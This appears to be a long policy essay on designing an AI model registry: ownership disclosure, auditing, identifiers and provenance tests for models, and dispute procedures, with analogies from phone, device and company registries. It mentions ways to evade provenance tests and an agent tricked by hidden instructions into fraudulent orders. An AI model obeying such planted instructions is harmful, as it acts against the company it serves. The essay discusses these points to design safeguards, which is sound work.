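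The choice of checker matters as much as the method. If developers hire their own auditors, an auditor who finds too much may lose the next contract. McKernon and colleagues argue against outsourcing, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft. British experience supports their argument. Three linked firms that helped set up more than 11,000 UK companies for overseas clients had carried out no money-laundering checks. Few governments have enough engineers to audit every training run, though, so a practical compromise is for the registry to choose the auditor and charge the developer.

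A registry operator can check every entry when there are ten developers, but not when there are thousands of deployed agents. For the larger case, Advani and colleagues recommend combining targeted and random checks, as tax inspectors do. Suppose a registry has 1,000 entries. Software flags 100 as suspicious, of which 40 are false, and another 45 false entries are among the 900 that look normal. Inspecting the 100 flagged entries would find 40 errors, while inspecting 100 entries at random would find only eight or nine. But the random inspection would show that about 8.5% of all entries are false, which the operator could not learn from the flagged ones. An operator that does only targeted checks will also never discover a new kind of lie that its software doesn't recognise. Using a fifth of inspections for random checks therefore seems worthwhile, even though they find fewer errors.

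### What to publish

McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything in the registry confidential. The public could find out only whether a developer had registered a particular model. They have good reasons. Thieves or saboteurs could use the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model. Competitors could copy details of a model's design, or cut corners on safety to catch up. Criminals could use test results to find the model that is best at something dangerous. Developers would also resist a confidential registry less, so it might exist sooner.

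Open Ownership's *Data protection and privacy in beneficial ownership disclosure* reports another objection to public registers, that they rely on criminals to report themselves. Confidential registers rely on them just as much and have fewer readers to notice when they lie.

Public registers are read far more than confidential ones. When Companies House charged for its records, it received about 6 million requests a year. After it dropped the charges in 2015, searches rose to more than 2 billion a year. Under Britain's confidential arrangements with its overseas territories and crown dependencies, law enforcement received information on owners only about 70 times in roughly two years. Most of the 2 billion searches were surely routine, but officials who must make a formal request for each record will rarely come across an error by chance.

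Publishing an entry helps to verify it only if outsiders have something to compare it with. Anyone can count the parameters in a model whose weights are public, see when a product went on sale, or repeat a benchmark through a customer account. An outside evaluator named in an entry can object if it never did the work. These fields should be public because outsiders can check them for free and rivals would learn little they don't already know. Outsiders can't inspect a developer's security measures or training code, so publishing those fields would create most of the danger while allowing hardly any checking.

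Computation falls in between. Outside researchers can only estimate it for most commercial models, but a published band, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, would let them flag figures that looked wrong without revealing how the model was trained. For the confidential fields, the registry could let a few vetted researchers analyse the whole database on its own computers. This would preserve the ability to search for patterns, which Europe lost. The EU ruling is a smaller obstacle here than it might seem, because it concerned people's private lives, and an AI entry mostly describes a company and its products, apart from owners and contacts.

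Each public entry should also show who last checked it and when. A bank could then distinguish a figure that an auditor has confirmed from one that only the developer has reported. Companies House similarly plans to add notes to its register where a person's identity check is overdue.

### New York's ownership form

Judging by this record, New York's rules on disclosing the owners of large AI developers have a strong scope but weak checks. Their 5% threshold for private companies is the one Advani and colleagues recommended for Britain. The five oligarchs with 20% each would all have to be listed, and a company could hide every owner only by splitting its shares among more than twenty people. The rules also ask for the owners of the past five years, which makes it harder to hide ownership by transferring shares to a friend the week before filing.

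But under the New York State Senate's text, developers must name "persons or entities", so a developer could apparently name an investment fund in the Cayman Islands without saying who owns the fund. Developers don't have to state how large each stake is, so nobody could add up the stakes to see whether an owner was missing. The text also doesn't mention any check on the answers, and the daily fine for leaving false information uncorrected has no effect until somebody discovers it. The federal database might have helped. Large companies were exempt from it, but until March 2025 many of the small American companies through which people hold shares were not.

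New York's office controls the form, so it could fix most of this by asking for the size of each stake, the individual behind each fund, and a copy of the share register. If eight developers each named 15 owners, two or three people could check all 120 names in a few weeks, whereas Companies House has to deal with about 5.5 million companies.

The law is also unclear about whether the published list of developers will show their owners, since it excludes only contact details. The office should publish the owners too, because former employees, investors and journalists often know who really put money into a company and could report errors.

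## Keeping identifiers attached to models that change

Suppose an auditor confirms a model's test results in March, and in April the developer retrains the model without renaming it. The registry entry still describes the March model correctly, but a customer who looks up the name in May will apply those results to the retrained model, which nobody has tested.

An identifier can fail in two ways. The thing it refers to can change while the identifier stays the same, or somebody can lose the identifier, copy it onto something else, or reuse it after the original is gone. Phone makers have struggled mostly with copying, and medical device makers with deciding when a changed product needs a new identifier. AI developers will have both problems, and their products change faster and cost almost nothing to copy.

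### Phones that share a number

Pakistan blocks phones by their IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), a 15-digit number. The first eight digits identify the model, and the manufacturer gets them from a body that works under the GSMA, the mobile industry's association. The manufacturer then gives each phone a six-digit serial number, so one model code is enough for a million phones. A formula produces the last digit from the other 14. GSMA's *TS.06 v28.1 IMEI Allocation and Approval Process* lists preventing duplicates among its overriding principles.

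The GSMA can make sure that no two manufacturers receive the same model code, but it relies on each manufacturer to use each serial number only once. The last digit helps detect most typing mistakes but not copied numbers, because a copied number has the correct last digit too.

In June 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut said that about 13,500 phones were using one IMEI, according to Udayavani's *Over 13,000 mobile phones found running on same IMEI, manufacturer booked* (2020). The apparent duplication came to light only because a police officer's new phone still didn't work properly after a repair. He took it to the force's cyber crime unit, which examined it and found the other phones with the same IMEI. The police opened a fraud case against the manufacturer and its service centre. Commsrisk's *Indian Police Find Same IMEI Used by 13,557 Handsets from Chinese Manufacturer* names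 the manufacturer as Vivo.

Bangladesh found copying on a much larger scale when it launched a national register of phones in January 2026. *Millions of ‘cloned handsets’ to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (2026) reports that a row of fourteen nines had appeared as the number on about 39.1 million phones over ten years. Another 1.95 million phones had used a number with only 12 digits, and 586,331 had used zero. A basic format check would have rejected the last two. It might not have caught 35227301738634, which 1.75 million phones had used, because it looks like a normal IMEI without its final digit.

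The figure of 39.1 million probably overstates the number of phones. TBS Graduates' *We assumed widespread use of cloned, fake phones* explains that the figure counts combinations of identity document, telephone number and IMEI, so one phone used with three telephone numbers would count three times. There were still far too many cloned phones to switch off without cutting off people who had bought theirs in good faith, and the government labelled the phones "grey" and left them working.

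Some people also found far too many phones listed under their national identity number. Network operators had uploaded more than three billion records, many of them old, and the system showed the upload date as the date of use. The identifiers may well have been correct, but the register did not show when each phone belonged to each person. Any registry that links one code to another therefore needs to record when each link starts and ends.

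### Codes for medical devices

Makers of medical devices put a Unique Device Identifier (UDI) on the label or on the device itself. eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* (2013) sets out the US rules, which divide the UDI into two parts. The device identifier is fixed and identifies the company and the specific version or model, such as a hip implant of one design and size. The production identifier varies and can give the batch, serial number, expiry date or date of manufacture. If one batch of implants is faulty, a hospital needs both parts to find the patients who received them.

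A company must assign a new device identifier when a change to the device produces a new version or model. It may reuse a discontinued model's identifier only if it brings back the same model unchanged. A company that relabels a device must assign a new identifier and keep a record linking it to the old one.

These are good rules, but they depend on what counts as a new version. The US definition of a version covers all devices with the same specifications, performance, size and composition "within limits set by the labeler". So the company that would have to do the paperwork for a new version also decides how much a device can change before it counts as one.

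The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) is stricter about software. As adopted, it requires a new device identifier for any modification that changes the software's original performance, its safety, its intended use or the interpretation of data, and it gives new or modified algorithms as an example. Minor revisions, such as bug fixes, security patches and changes that only make the program run faster, need only a new production identifier. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on these rules, *MDCG 2018-5* (2018), adds that a change of interface language requires a new device identifier.

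An AI developer would find this line hard to apply, because retraining a model to correct one kind of answer may change its answers to thousands of unrelated questions, and the developer will not know which ones without testing. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually say which functions a bug fix affects.

A code on a label is useful only if people record it. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* cites a South Korean study by Choi and colleagues, who compared nearly 2 million registered unique device identifiers (UDIs) with the 42,171 codes used for insurance claims. Only 33% of the claim codes were linked to any registered UDI, and each of those was linked to 53 on average. An insurer that learnt of a fault in one device could at best narrow its search to claims for a group of about 53 devices.

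Recording has been slow in the United States too. A standards committee recommended adding UDIs to medical claim forms in 2019, six years after the US rule, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Decision to include medical device identification on claims forms major victory* (2019). In April 2026, according to FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System*, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, proposed a measure that would have each hospital answer yes or no to whether it had used certified electronic records to capture the complete UDI of each implant. The answers wouldn't show what share of implants had a recorded UDI, because a hospital that had recorded 990 out of 1,000 would presumably have to answer no, as would one that had recorded none.

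### The EU's device database

The EU adopted its device regulation in 2017, but registration in its central database, EUDAMED, did not become compulsory until 28 May 2026. Companies must now register a new device before they sell the first unit. They had until 28 November 2026 to register devices already on the market, and older certificates are due by 28 May 2027, according to *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator, HPRA.

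MedDeviceGuide's *EUDAMED at Scale* (2026) counted 1,292,737 device identifiers in the database in March 2026, when registration was still voluntary. One Japanese maker of dental products held 56,156 of them, or 4.3%, because each size or material can be a separate item. Separate identifiers help a dentist reorder the right tooth, but they make the total a poor guide to how many distinct products the database covers.

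Only 1.2% of the identifiers belonged to devices that were no longer on the market. Turkish companies had marked 6 of their 145,792 as withdrawn. MedDeviceGuide takes this as a sign that those companies actively maintain their entries, but they may instead have stopped selling some devices without recording it. When a change doesn't require a new identifier, the regulation gives manufacturers 30 days to update the record. *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* (2026), a statement from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, stressed that compliance depends on keeping records accurate and consistent as well as on filing them.

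### Codes that lead nowhere

Scholarly publishers identify articles with Digital Object Identifiers (DOIs), which are designed to outlast web addresses. A DOI directs readers to an article through a central service, and a publisher that moves the article gives the service the new address. If the publisher forgets, the DOI remains valid but no longer leads to the article.

Klein and Balakireva (2020), in *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, requested the same DOIs by different methods and from different networks, and found that publishers' websites did not respond consistently. A link that opens for a reader in a university library may therefore fail for a program that checks it from elsewhere. The operator of an AI registry would need to test its links regularly and in more than one way, especially if other people's software relies on them.

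Even a working DOI shows only where a document is. Chan and colleagues note that DOIs are as open to impersonation as researchers' ORCID numbers, so an author could print any DOI at the top of any article. The temptation is greater with AI models, because a trusted model's identifier could help sell a different model.

### Names, hashes, signatures and tests

The simplest identifier for a model is the name its developer gives it. A name is easy to remember and works for any model, whether or not the weights are public. But a developer can put a new model behind an old name in seconds, and anyone else can put the name on their own product. A provider can avoid some of the confusion by adding a date to the name and never changing which model the dated name refers to.

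A cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file, is much harder to misuse. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Two different files are so unlikely to share a hash by accident that a match is, for practical purposes, proof that the files are identical.

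A hash mismatch proves very little, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash without changing the model's answers, and so does altering one weight by a tiny amount. Someone who wants to hide where a model came from can therefore always avoid a match.

A model's behaviour can also change while the hash of its weights stays the same, because the rules for splitting text into tokens may be in a separate file, and the provider's standing instructions usually are. A registry should therefore ask for the hash of a list of the hashes of every file needed to reproduce the model's answers. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive those files, so they can't check the hash and have to trust the provider.

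A signature links the hash to a person or company. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. *AgentHub* notes that Maven Central, a repository of Java code, already requires a signature on every item.

Signatures have the same weakness as hashes, because a signature on the original weights does not match an altered copy. Deleting the signature also does not stop a model from running. Anyone who steals the developer's secret key can sign anything in the developer's name. A signature remains mathematically valid after the developer withdraws the model, so customers need the registry to learn of the withdrawal.

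### Testing whether two models are related

Hashes and signatures identify files, whereas statistical tests look for similarities in models' outputs, which are much harder to remove. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that compares two models' outputs to determine whether one model derives from the other. Because unrelated models often give similar outputs too, the test uses their similarity as a baseline and reports a relationship only if the suspected pair is significantly more alike. It doesn't need access to the weights, so it can work on a model available only through an interface.

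The researchers tried the test on two collections with more than 600 models in total. Of the models it identified as derived, 90% to 95% really were (its precision). It found 80% to 90% of all the derived models (its recall).

Those are good results for a test that sees only outputs, but its precision would be lower in a search of a whole market. If half of the pairs in the collections were related, a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 85% would mean that the test wrongly flagged about 7% of the unrelated pairs. Suppose a registry's operator used the test to compare one original with 10,000 other models, 100 of which derived from it. The test would find 85 of the derivatives and wrongly flag about 680 other models, so only one in nine flagged models would be a real derivative. An operator could reasonably use such a result to decide whom to ask for training records, but not to impose a fine.

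The error rates may also differ for frontier models. The largest model in the collections had 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the 500 billion in the earlier example of a training run. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could train it further until its answers no longer resembled the original's, or filter its answers before returning them. Distillation could cause the opposite error, because a model trained on another's answers may closely resemble it without containing any of its weights. Whether such a model counts as a derivative depends on the registry's rules.

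A similar method can check whether an interface serves the model it names. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. It compared the whole spread of answers instead of single ones because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Of 31 services, 11 gave a different spread from Meta's weights. In trials with deliberately altered models, the test typically detected the alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per question.

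A difference does not prove fraud, because the service may have compressed the model to save money, and most customers might never notice. But the registry's test results would then describe a model those customers were not using.

The comparison needs a reference copy, which outsiders don't have if the developer keeps the weights private. The registry's evaluator could instead collect a set of answers when the developer files the registration, keep the questions secret, and ask them again each month through an ordinary customer account. If the operator tested 1,000 services a month and the test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly contact about ten honest providers a month. If it repeated each failed test before contacting anyone, and chance errors in the two tests were independent, it would wrongly contact about one every ten months.

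### What happens to one open model

Suppose a developer called Alder publishes the weights of a model called Heron and registers its name, hash and signature. Heron has 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, so the weights take up 140 gigabytes.

A hobbyist compresses Heron by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which cuts the file to about 35 gigabytes. A law firm then fine-tunes the compressed model on contracts. A start-up merges the law firm's model with another called Osprey by averaging their weights, and sells access to the result as "LexHelp". Two months later, the start-up replaces the model behind LexHelp with a newer one without telling anyone.

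The table shows which identifiers still lead back to Heron after each step. The last column assumes that everybody passes on the registry code of the model they started from.

| Step | The name "Heron" | Alder's hash and signature | Test of relatedness | Registry code of the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Usually, with a suffix | No | Probably | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | If the law firm keeps it | No | Probably | Yes |
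| Merged | Probably not | No | Perhaps, though it may point only to Osprey | Yes, if the form has room for two parents |
| Served as LexHelp | No | No | Perhaps, since it works through an interface | Yes, if the interface sends the code |
| Silently updated | No | No | Depends on the new model | Only to the old model, until the start-up updates it |

Alder's hash and signature fail at the first step, even though the compressed model may give almost the same answers as the original. The hobbyist, the law firm and the start-up can each calculate a hash for their own file, but nobody can tell from two hashes that one file came from the other, so somebody has to record which file each one came from.

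The silent update is a different kind of failure because nothing appears to be missing. The name LexHelp still works, and its entry still lists a parent and test results, but both belong to the previous model. A customer could discover the change by comparing new answers with saved ones, though most would have no reason to save any.

Suppose Alder discovers a serious flaw in Heron and wants to warn everyone who uses a model based on it. Reaching LexHelp's customers before the update requires four links: from Heron to the compressed model, to the law firm's model, to the merged model, and to the service. If people record each link 80% of the time, all four are recorded only 41% of the time. To raise that to 90%, they would have to record each link more than 97% of the time.

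Tests could fill some of the gaps. If a test found 85% of the missing links, each link would be available 97% of the time, and the chain would be complete about 89% of the time. This is optimistic, because somebody who deliberately left out a parent's code may also have disguised the model, and the test might not detect Heron after the merger. It would make more sense to use tests to check the records than to replace them.

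### A code with four layers

A single code for "the model" can't serve both people trying to find the responsible company, who need it to change rarely, and people relying on test results, who need it to change more often. One solution, based on the two-part device code, is to give separate numbers to the parts that change at different speeds. For AI, four layers seem to be enough.

| Layer | What it identifies | When it gets a new number |
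|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The company that answers for the model or service | When a different legal entity takes over |
| Family | Everything an organisation makes from one large training run | When the organisation does a new large run, or modifies someone else's model |
| Version | One exact set of weights and supporting files | When any of those files changes |
| Deployment | A service that one organisation offers, with its instructions, tools and filters | When the organisation starts a separate service |

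The family layer matches what one EU notification covers, and the organisation layer could use the Legal Entity Identifier. Each deployment would also have a revision number that increases whenever the provider switches to another version or changes the instructions, tools or filters.

The registry should keep the four numbers separate, with none containing another, and store the links between them along with the dates of each link. The US device identifier includes the company as well as the model, which is convenient but causes problems when the company changes. If every Heron code began with Alder's number and Alder sold Heron, either the codes would identify the wrong company or they would have to be replaced, and everyone who had built on Heron would have to update their records.

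A model should get a new version number whenever the hash of its files changes, so that the developer doesn't have to judge whether a change is big enough. The developer's software can send the registry the new hash and the date, so a model that changes every week would create 52 short records a year without anyone filling in a form. A person would have to update the full entry only if the change affected the model's intended use or safeguards, or moved its score on a standard set of tests by more than a fixed margin. This keeps the useful part of the EU's distinction between major and minor revisions, but replaces much of the developer's judgment with a measurement.

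Providers should send the deployment number, its revision and the version number with every answer from an interface. Similarly, the EU's device regulation already requires medical software without a screen to be able to transmit its UDI to other programs through an interface. The start-up could still swap the model behind LexHelp, but it would have to send either the new number, which customers' software could notice, or a false one. Monthly tests like those described above would give it some reason to send the correct number.

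Some services adjust a model for each customer, and a separate deployment number for every customer could create millions of entries. For devices such as scanners that a manufacturer can assemble in many ways, the EU uses one device identifier for a whole group of possible configurations and a separate production identifier for each machine. An AI provider could similarly register the range of settings that customers may choose and keep its own record of each customer's choices.

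Anyone who changes the weights of someone else's model should get a new family number under their own organisation and list the version numbers of all the modified model's parents. This follows the American rule for relabelled devices, which requires a new code and a record of the old one. The original developer should not have to answer for someone else's changes, but investigators need to be able to find the original model.

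Many hobbyists and small firms have no duty to register a modified model, and such a duty would be hard to enforce. The parent's number can still stay with the model. Alder could put Heron's number in a small text file beside the weights, and the licence could require anyone who modifies Heron to keep the file and add to it. If the start-up later registered LexHelp, its entry could then link back to Heron even though neither the hobbyist nor the law firm had registered anything. A dishonest modifier would delete the file, but most broken links probably result from oversight.

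If Alder sells Heron to another company, the family and version numbers should stay the same, because the weights are the same. On the day of the sale, the registry would end Alder's link to Heron and start the buyer's. Both links would remain visible, because a person whom Heron harmed before the sale may have a claim against Alder. The buyer would sign the existing hashes with its own key, and the registry would stop accepting new statements about Heron signed with Alder's key.

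Selling weights can be messier than selling a factory because the seller can keep a copy. If both companies continue to develop Heron, the buyer should keep the family number and Alder should start a new family that lists the last shared version as its parent. Otherwise two different models could both be the next version of Heron, and a customer would not know which company's test results to read.

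When a model is withdrawn, the registry should mark its entry as withdrawn and never delete the entry or reuse its number. EUDAMED keeps data on medical devices that are no longer for sale, since patients may carry an implant for decades after the manufacturer stops making it. Copies of an open-weight model can last just as long after it is withdrawn.

The entry should also give the reason. *AgentHub* proposes several states for an agent, including active, deprecated, retired and revoked, each with a date and an explanation. "Retired" could mean that the developer has stopped supporting a harmless old model, while "revoked" would mean that customers should stop using the model. The registry could then follow the recorded links and warn the owners of every model made from a revoked one. It shouldn't switch those models off automatically. *AgentHub* describes an incident in which the removal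 of one trivial package from npm, a library of JavaScript code, disrupted thousands of projects that depended on it.

The numbers also have to remain usable if the organisation that issues them stops doing so. In the United States, private agencies accredited by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issue the unique identifiers for medical devices. If an agency gives up its accreditation, companies may keep using the codes they already have, and the FDA can issue codes itself if no accredited agency is left. An AI registry could lose its funding or its legal basis, as the American register of company owners largely did. The law that creates the registry should require it to deposit a copy of the public numbers and links with another institution, so that a later registry could continue from them instead of giving every model a new number.

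## Settling disputes over entries

When a model or agent keeps the same registry number for years, people have good reason to dispute the contents of its entry. Five kinds of dispute seem likely in an AI registry.

| Dispute | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A developer says its model does not have to be listed | The authority that applies the rule |
| Responsibility | A start-up and its supplier each say the other answers for a model | The two companies by agreement, or else a regulator or court |
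| False entry or impersonation | A company finds its name on an agent it has never heard of | The registry's operator, with an appeal to a court |
| Name | Two companies each sell a model called Heron | An outside panel, if one of them chose the name to deceive |
| Removal | A person wants their name taken off an entry | The operator, under a published rule |

The operator also needs rules for what the entry shows during the dispute and for who loses if one side doesn't reply. Older registries have differed widely on both.

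### Songs with more than 100% ownership

Suppose two songwriters each own half of a song, and an unrelated publisher registers a claim to 30% of it. The claims now add up to 130%, which the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) calls an overclaim. According to The MLC's *Overclaims*, everyone with a claim gets an automatic e-mail, and any of them can end the conflict by reducing or giving up their share.

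If nobody backs down, the next steps depend on how long each claim has been on file. Under The MLC's *Dispute Policy* (2021), a claim registered more than 90 days before the conflict is "existing", and a later one is "new". The new claimant has 30 days to correct its claim or support it with a document such as a signed publishing contract. The MLC holds back the royalties only after the new claimant does so, and then gives the existing claimants 30 days to send their own documents. If all the claims are new, everyone has the same 30 days and The MLC holds the royalties from the start.

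The MLC then adds up the documented claims. If they total 100% or less, it accepts them and releases the money. If they total more, it keeps the money until all the parties agree in writing or a court decides. It does not judge who is right or verify the documents.

Requiring the new claimant to produce documents first protects owners from careless claims, but much less from a determined liar. A claimant without a contract can send a notarised declaration that sets out its claim and explains why it has no contract, and the notary checks only who signed it, not whether the claim is true. If the song earns $10,000 a month and the MLC freezes only the disputed 30%, the owners lose the use of $3,000 a month, or $72,000 after two years. They might well pay the false claimant $10,000 to drop the claim. The 90-day rule can also work against the true owner. Somebody who falsely claims an unregistered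 song and goes unchallenged for three months becomes the existing claimant, so the songwriter who turns up later has to produce documents first. The MLC leaves the publishers to sort out any royalties it has already paid.

Disputes hold up only about 4% of the money the MLC has yet to pay out, but the amount held up in older disputes is barely falling. According to The MLC's *Annual Report 2025*, in the year to March 2026 the disputed amount fell by 27% for songs streamed in 2024, 17% for 2023, 7% for 2022 and only 1% for 2021. These are net figures, so new disputes may have replaced some that ended. Still, it looks as though parties who can agree do so within two or three years, while other disputes remain unresolved because they have no deadline.

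The MLC treats silence differently in disputes over correcting past payments. If one side does not answer within 30 days, or within another 30 days after a reminder, the MLC may presume that side consents. This resolves cases quickly, but a small publisher could lose money because it missed two e-mails.

Even an operator that refuses to judge disputes has to choose such defaults, and it can choose badly. The MLC adopted a policy on "terminations", in which songwriters take back rights they signed away years earlier. The policy conflicted with the U.S. Copyright Office's earlier guidance, and the Office then began a rulemaking. The final rule provides for corrections to royalties. An AI registry's default rules should therefore go through public consultation before anyone depends on them.

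The MLC's rules are based on the assumption that people want to be named on an entry because it brings them money, and claims to a song can add up to 130%. A company whose model has caused harm wants to avoid being named, so there may be no claims of responsibility for the model at all. If an AI registry listed only companies that currently accepted responsibility, the model could have no responsible party listed when somebody needed one. It would be safer to keep the last company that accepted responsibility on the entry until another accepts it, or until a regulator or court decides otherwise.

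### Who may use a name

A trademark owner can recover a web address without going to court through the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). The owner complains to an approved body, most often the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and an independent panel decides from written arguments. The owner has to prove three things:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
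2. The holder has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The panel can transfer the name to the owner, cancel it, or leave it where it is. It can't award damages, and a holder who loses can still go to court.

WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). These figures include disputes over national domains under policies similar to the UDRP. They exclude cases handled by WIPO's rivals, which together issued about 44% of UDRP decisions in 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*.

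Complainants usually win domain name disputes at WIPO. DomainGang's *#WIPO press release claims all #UDRP filings are about #cybersquatting* quotes a tally of about 50,000 cases up to November 2020. Panels transferred or cancelled the name in 34,691 cases and rejected the complaint in 3,912, so complainants won about 90% of those decisions. Another 10,167 cases ended early. Trademark owners may win so often because they complain mainly when the case is clear, but the procedure could also favour them. DomainGang notes that courts later reversed some of the transfers.

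The procedure works on a large scale because the three questions are narrow. Many cases are plain fraud. In one that WIPO describes, a scheme using a lookalike domain name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. Others need more judgment. When one holder argued that a disputed name was just a combination of Greek, Turkish and English words, the panel asked for evidence that the whole name meant something apart from the complainant's brand.

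An AI registry should need this procedure less often because it identifies models by number. If two developers each name a model Heron in good faith, the registry can list both models with their developers' names. A panel would only have to decide whether someone had chosen a name to deceive people.

The UDRP's usual remedy, transferring the disputed web address to the trademark owner, would also be wrong for an AI registry. A trademark owner wants the address, but a victim of impersonation wouldn't want the fraudster's agent number, because the transfer would make the victim the listed party for everything the fraudster's agent had done. The panel should take away the name and leave the number with whoever registered it.

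### False addresses and directors

Companies House can remove a false address from the UK's company register without an outside panel. Under *The Registered Office Address (Rectification of Register) Regulations 2024*, anyone can report an address they think a company should not be using. If the registrar agrees, it normally gives the company 14 days to supply a new address or prove that the old one is appropriate. The registrar may treat a failure to object as sufficient evidence that the address is wrong. It can also act without notice if it sees no need for a period of objections.

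The registrar then replaces the address with a default one, which is either the registrar's own address or a post office box. The company has 28 days to appeal to a court or supply a proper address. If it does neither, it commits an offence, and the registrar can publish a notice that it will strike the company off in two months. A company that ignores every letter can therefore cease to exist about 100 days after the first one. An unsuccessful applicant can also appeal.

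Two details would be worth copying in an AI registry. People can still validly deliver legal papers to the old address for 14 days after the change, so a lawsuit does not fail because its papers were already in the post. After the company is struck off, its directors and members keep any liability they already had. Otherwise a fraudster might willingly let the registrar dissolve the company to escape liability.

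Disputes over falsely listed directors are harder to settle, because the registrar has to decide whether the person agreed to the role. Fieldfisher's *Director and registered office disputes* describes a procedure from 2016 under which a person could deny having agreed to be a director, and the company then had 28 days to prove that they had. Putting the burden on the company makes sense, because it should have a signed consent on file and an innocent person can hardly prove that they never signed one.

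Some victims still had to go to court. Gateley's *Removing false Companies House listing linking client to sanctioned politician* describes a man who needed a court order in July 2023 to get his name off a company's entry. The judge said someone had used the man's name "entirely dishonestly". Companies House can now remove such an entry itself if it is satisfied the information is false.

A rule that counts a company's silence against it can also help the guilty. Suppose a real director who is about to be sued tells the registrar that they never consented to the appointment, and the company, which the director controls, doesn't reply. The registrar removes the name, and the person suing can no longer find it on the register.

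When Australia's companies regulator accepts that somebody did not consent to be a company officeholder, it removes them so completely that "it will be like you were never on the register", according to ASIC's *If you did not consent to be a company officeholder*. This is fair to a victim of identity theft, but if the denial was a lie, it erases the record of that person's link to the company. An AI registry could instead hide the name from the public and keep the person's link to the entry, the denial and the evidence for investigators. *AgentHub* proposes a log of changes that people can add to but not delete from, though it leaves open who should have the authority to revoke an agent's entry.

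### Compensation for mistakes

Unusually, land registries pay compensation for mistakes. If a forger sells somebody's house to an innocent buyer, the owner and the buyer may both have a good claim to it, but only one can keep it. In England and Wales the state guarantees the register, so the other person can usually claim compensation from HM Land Registry.

The guarantee is cheap. HM Land Registry (2026) reports spending £1.6 million, including legal costs, on 948 claims in 2025–26, and £6.0 million on about 750 claims the year before. It receives over 4 million applications a year to change the register, so the guarantee cost less than 40p per application in 2025–26 and about £1.40 the year before.

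Little of the money goes to victims of fraud. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports 86 fraudulent applications among more than 4.4 million in 2024–25, and payments of less than £400,000 on four claims for fraud and forgery. Some frauds may have gone unnoticed, but on these figures more than nine tenths of the cost came from other claims.

Stopping a false entry before it takes effect keeps costs down. A free service with more than 900,000 accounts alerts owners as soon as somebody applies to change a property's records, so they can object. In one case, a report to the fraud line led staff to 29 linked applications, which they cancelled, and the main offender went to prison for ten years. An AI registry could send similar alerts very cheaply. If somebody registers an agent in a company's name, the registry should ask that company to confirm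 before the entry takes effect.

A registry operator that pays for its mistakes also has a reason to avoid them. The loss from a wrong entry about a house is unlikely to exceed the value of the house, but a wrong entry about a widely used model could affect millions of people. An AI registry's guarantee should therefore cover errors in its records, up to a fixed limit, but not harm caused by a correctly listed model.

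### Challenging an EU classification

Disputes about scope are mostly between a developer and the state. In the EU, Article 52, as published on the European Commission's site, requires a provider that thinks its model is an exception to the computation threshold to include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, it must reject them, and the model counts as having systemic risk.

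The provider therefore has to prove its case, which is sensible because it has the model and the test results. It also has to do so early, because the two-week notification period can start before the provider has finished training the model, let alone tested it.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and no rule for how to treat the model in the meantime. Since the Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, the natural reading is that the provider's extra duties apply until the Commission accepts its arguments. If those duties were suspended during the review, nearly every provider would have a reason to submit arguments, however weak, to delay them.

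The Commission can designate models that a provider should have notified it about but didn't, as well as models below the threshold. A provider therefore can't keep a known model out of the EU's rules by staying silent.

The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March, the provider can first ask on 1 September. If the Commission then confirms the designation on 1 November, the provider has to wait until 1 May to ask again.

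This stops providers from repeatedly reopening the argument, but it works better for changes in the facts than for mistakes. If the Commission misread a test result, the error would not be a reason that had arisen since the decision, so the provider would probably have to go to the EU's courts. Many developers would also have replaced the model before the six months ended. A short window for correcting obvious errors, perhaps 14 days, would fix this without weakening the rest of the procedure. The reassessment right also applies only to models that the Commission has designated, and Article 52 gives no similar right to a provider whose arguments failed when it notified the Commission.

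### A copied identifier

None of these procedures is fast enough for an agent that is spending money. Suppose company A has registered a purchasing agent. The agent's entry lists its number, an emergency contact and the public key for checking its signature. At 9 a.m. a supplier tells the registry that an agent using that number has placed 30 fraudulent orders since midnight. A says that company B copied the number.

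The operator can deal with the entry without knowing who committed the fraud. It should first ask the supplier for the orders and check whether A's key signed them.

**If the signatures are missing or wrong,** the number alone proves nothing against A. A's entry should stay active, with a warning to accept only signed orders. Suspending it would stop A's honest agent but not the fraudster, who could copy another company's number within minutes. The supplier could easily have checked the signature, so it bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the fraudster.

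**If the signatures are valid,** three explanations remain. A's agent may have placed the orders, perhaps because somebody tricked it with hidden instructions. Somebody may have stolen A's secret key. Or somebody may have broken into the registry and replaced A's public key with their own. The last is plausible. ACCA's *The latest Companies House updates* describes a flaw, reported to Companies House in March 2026, that could have let a logged-in user change another company's details.

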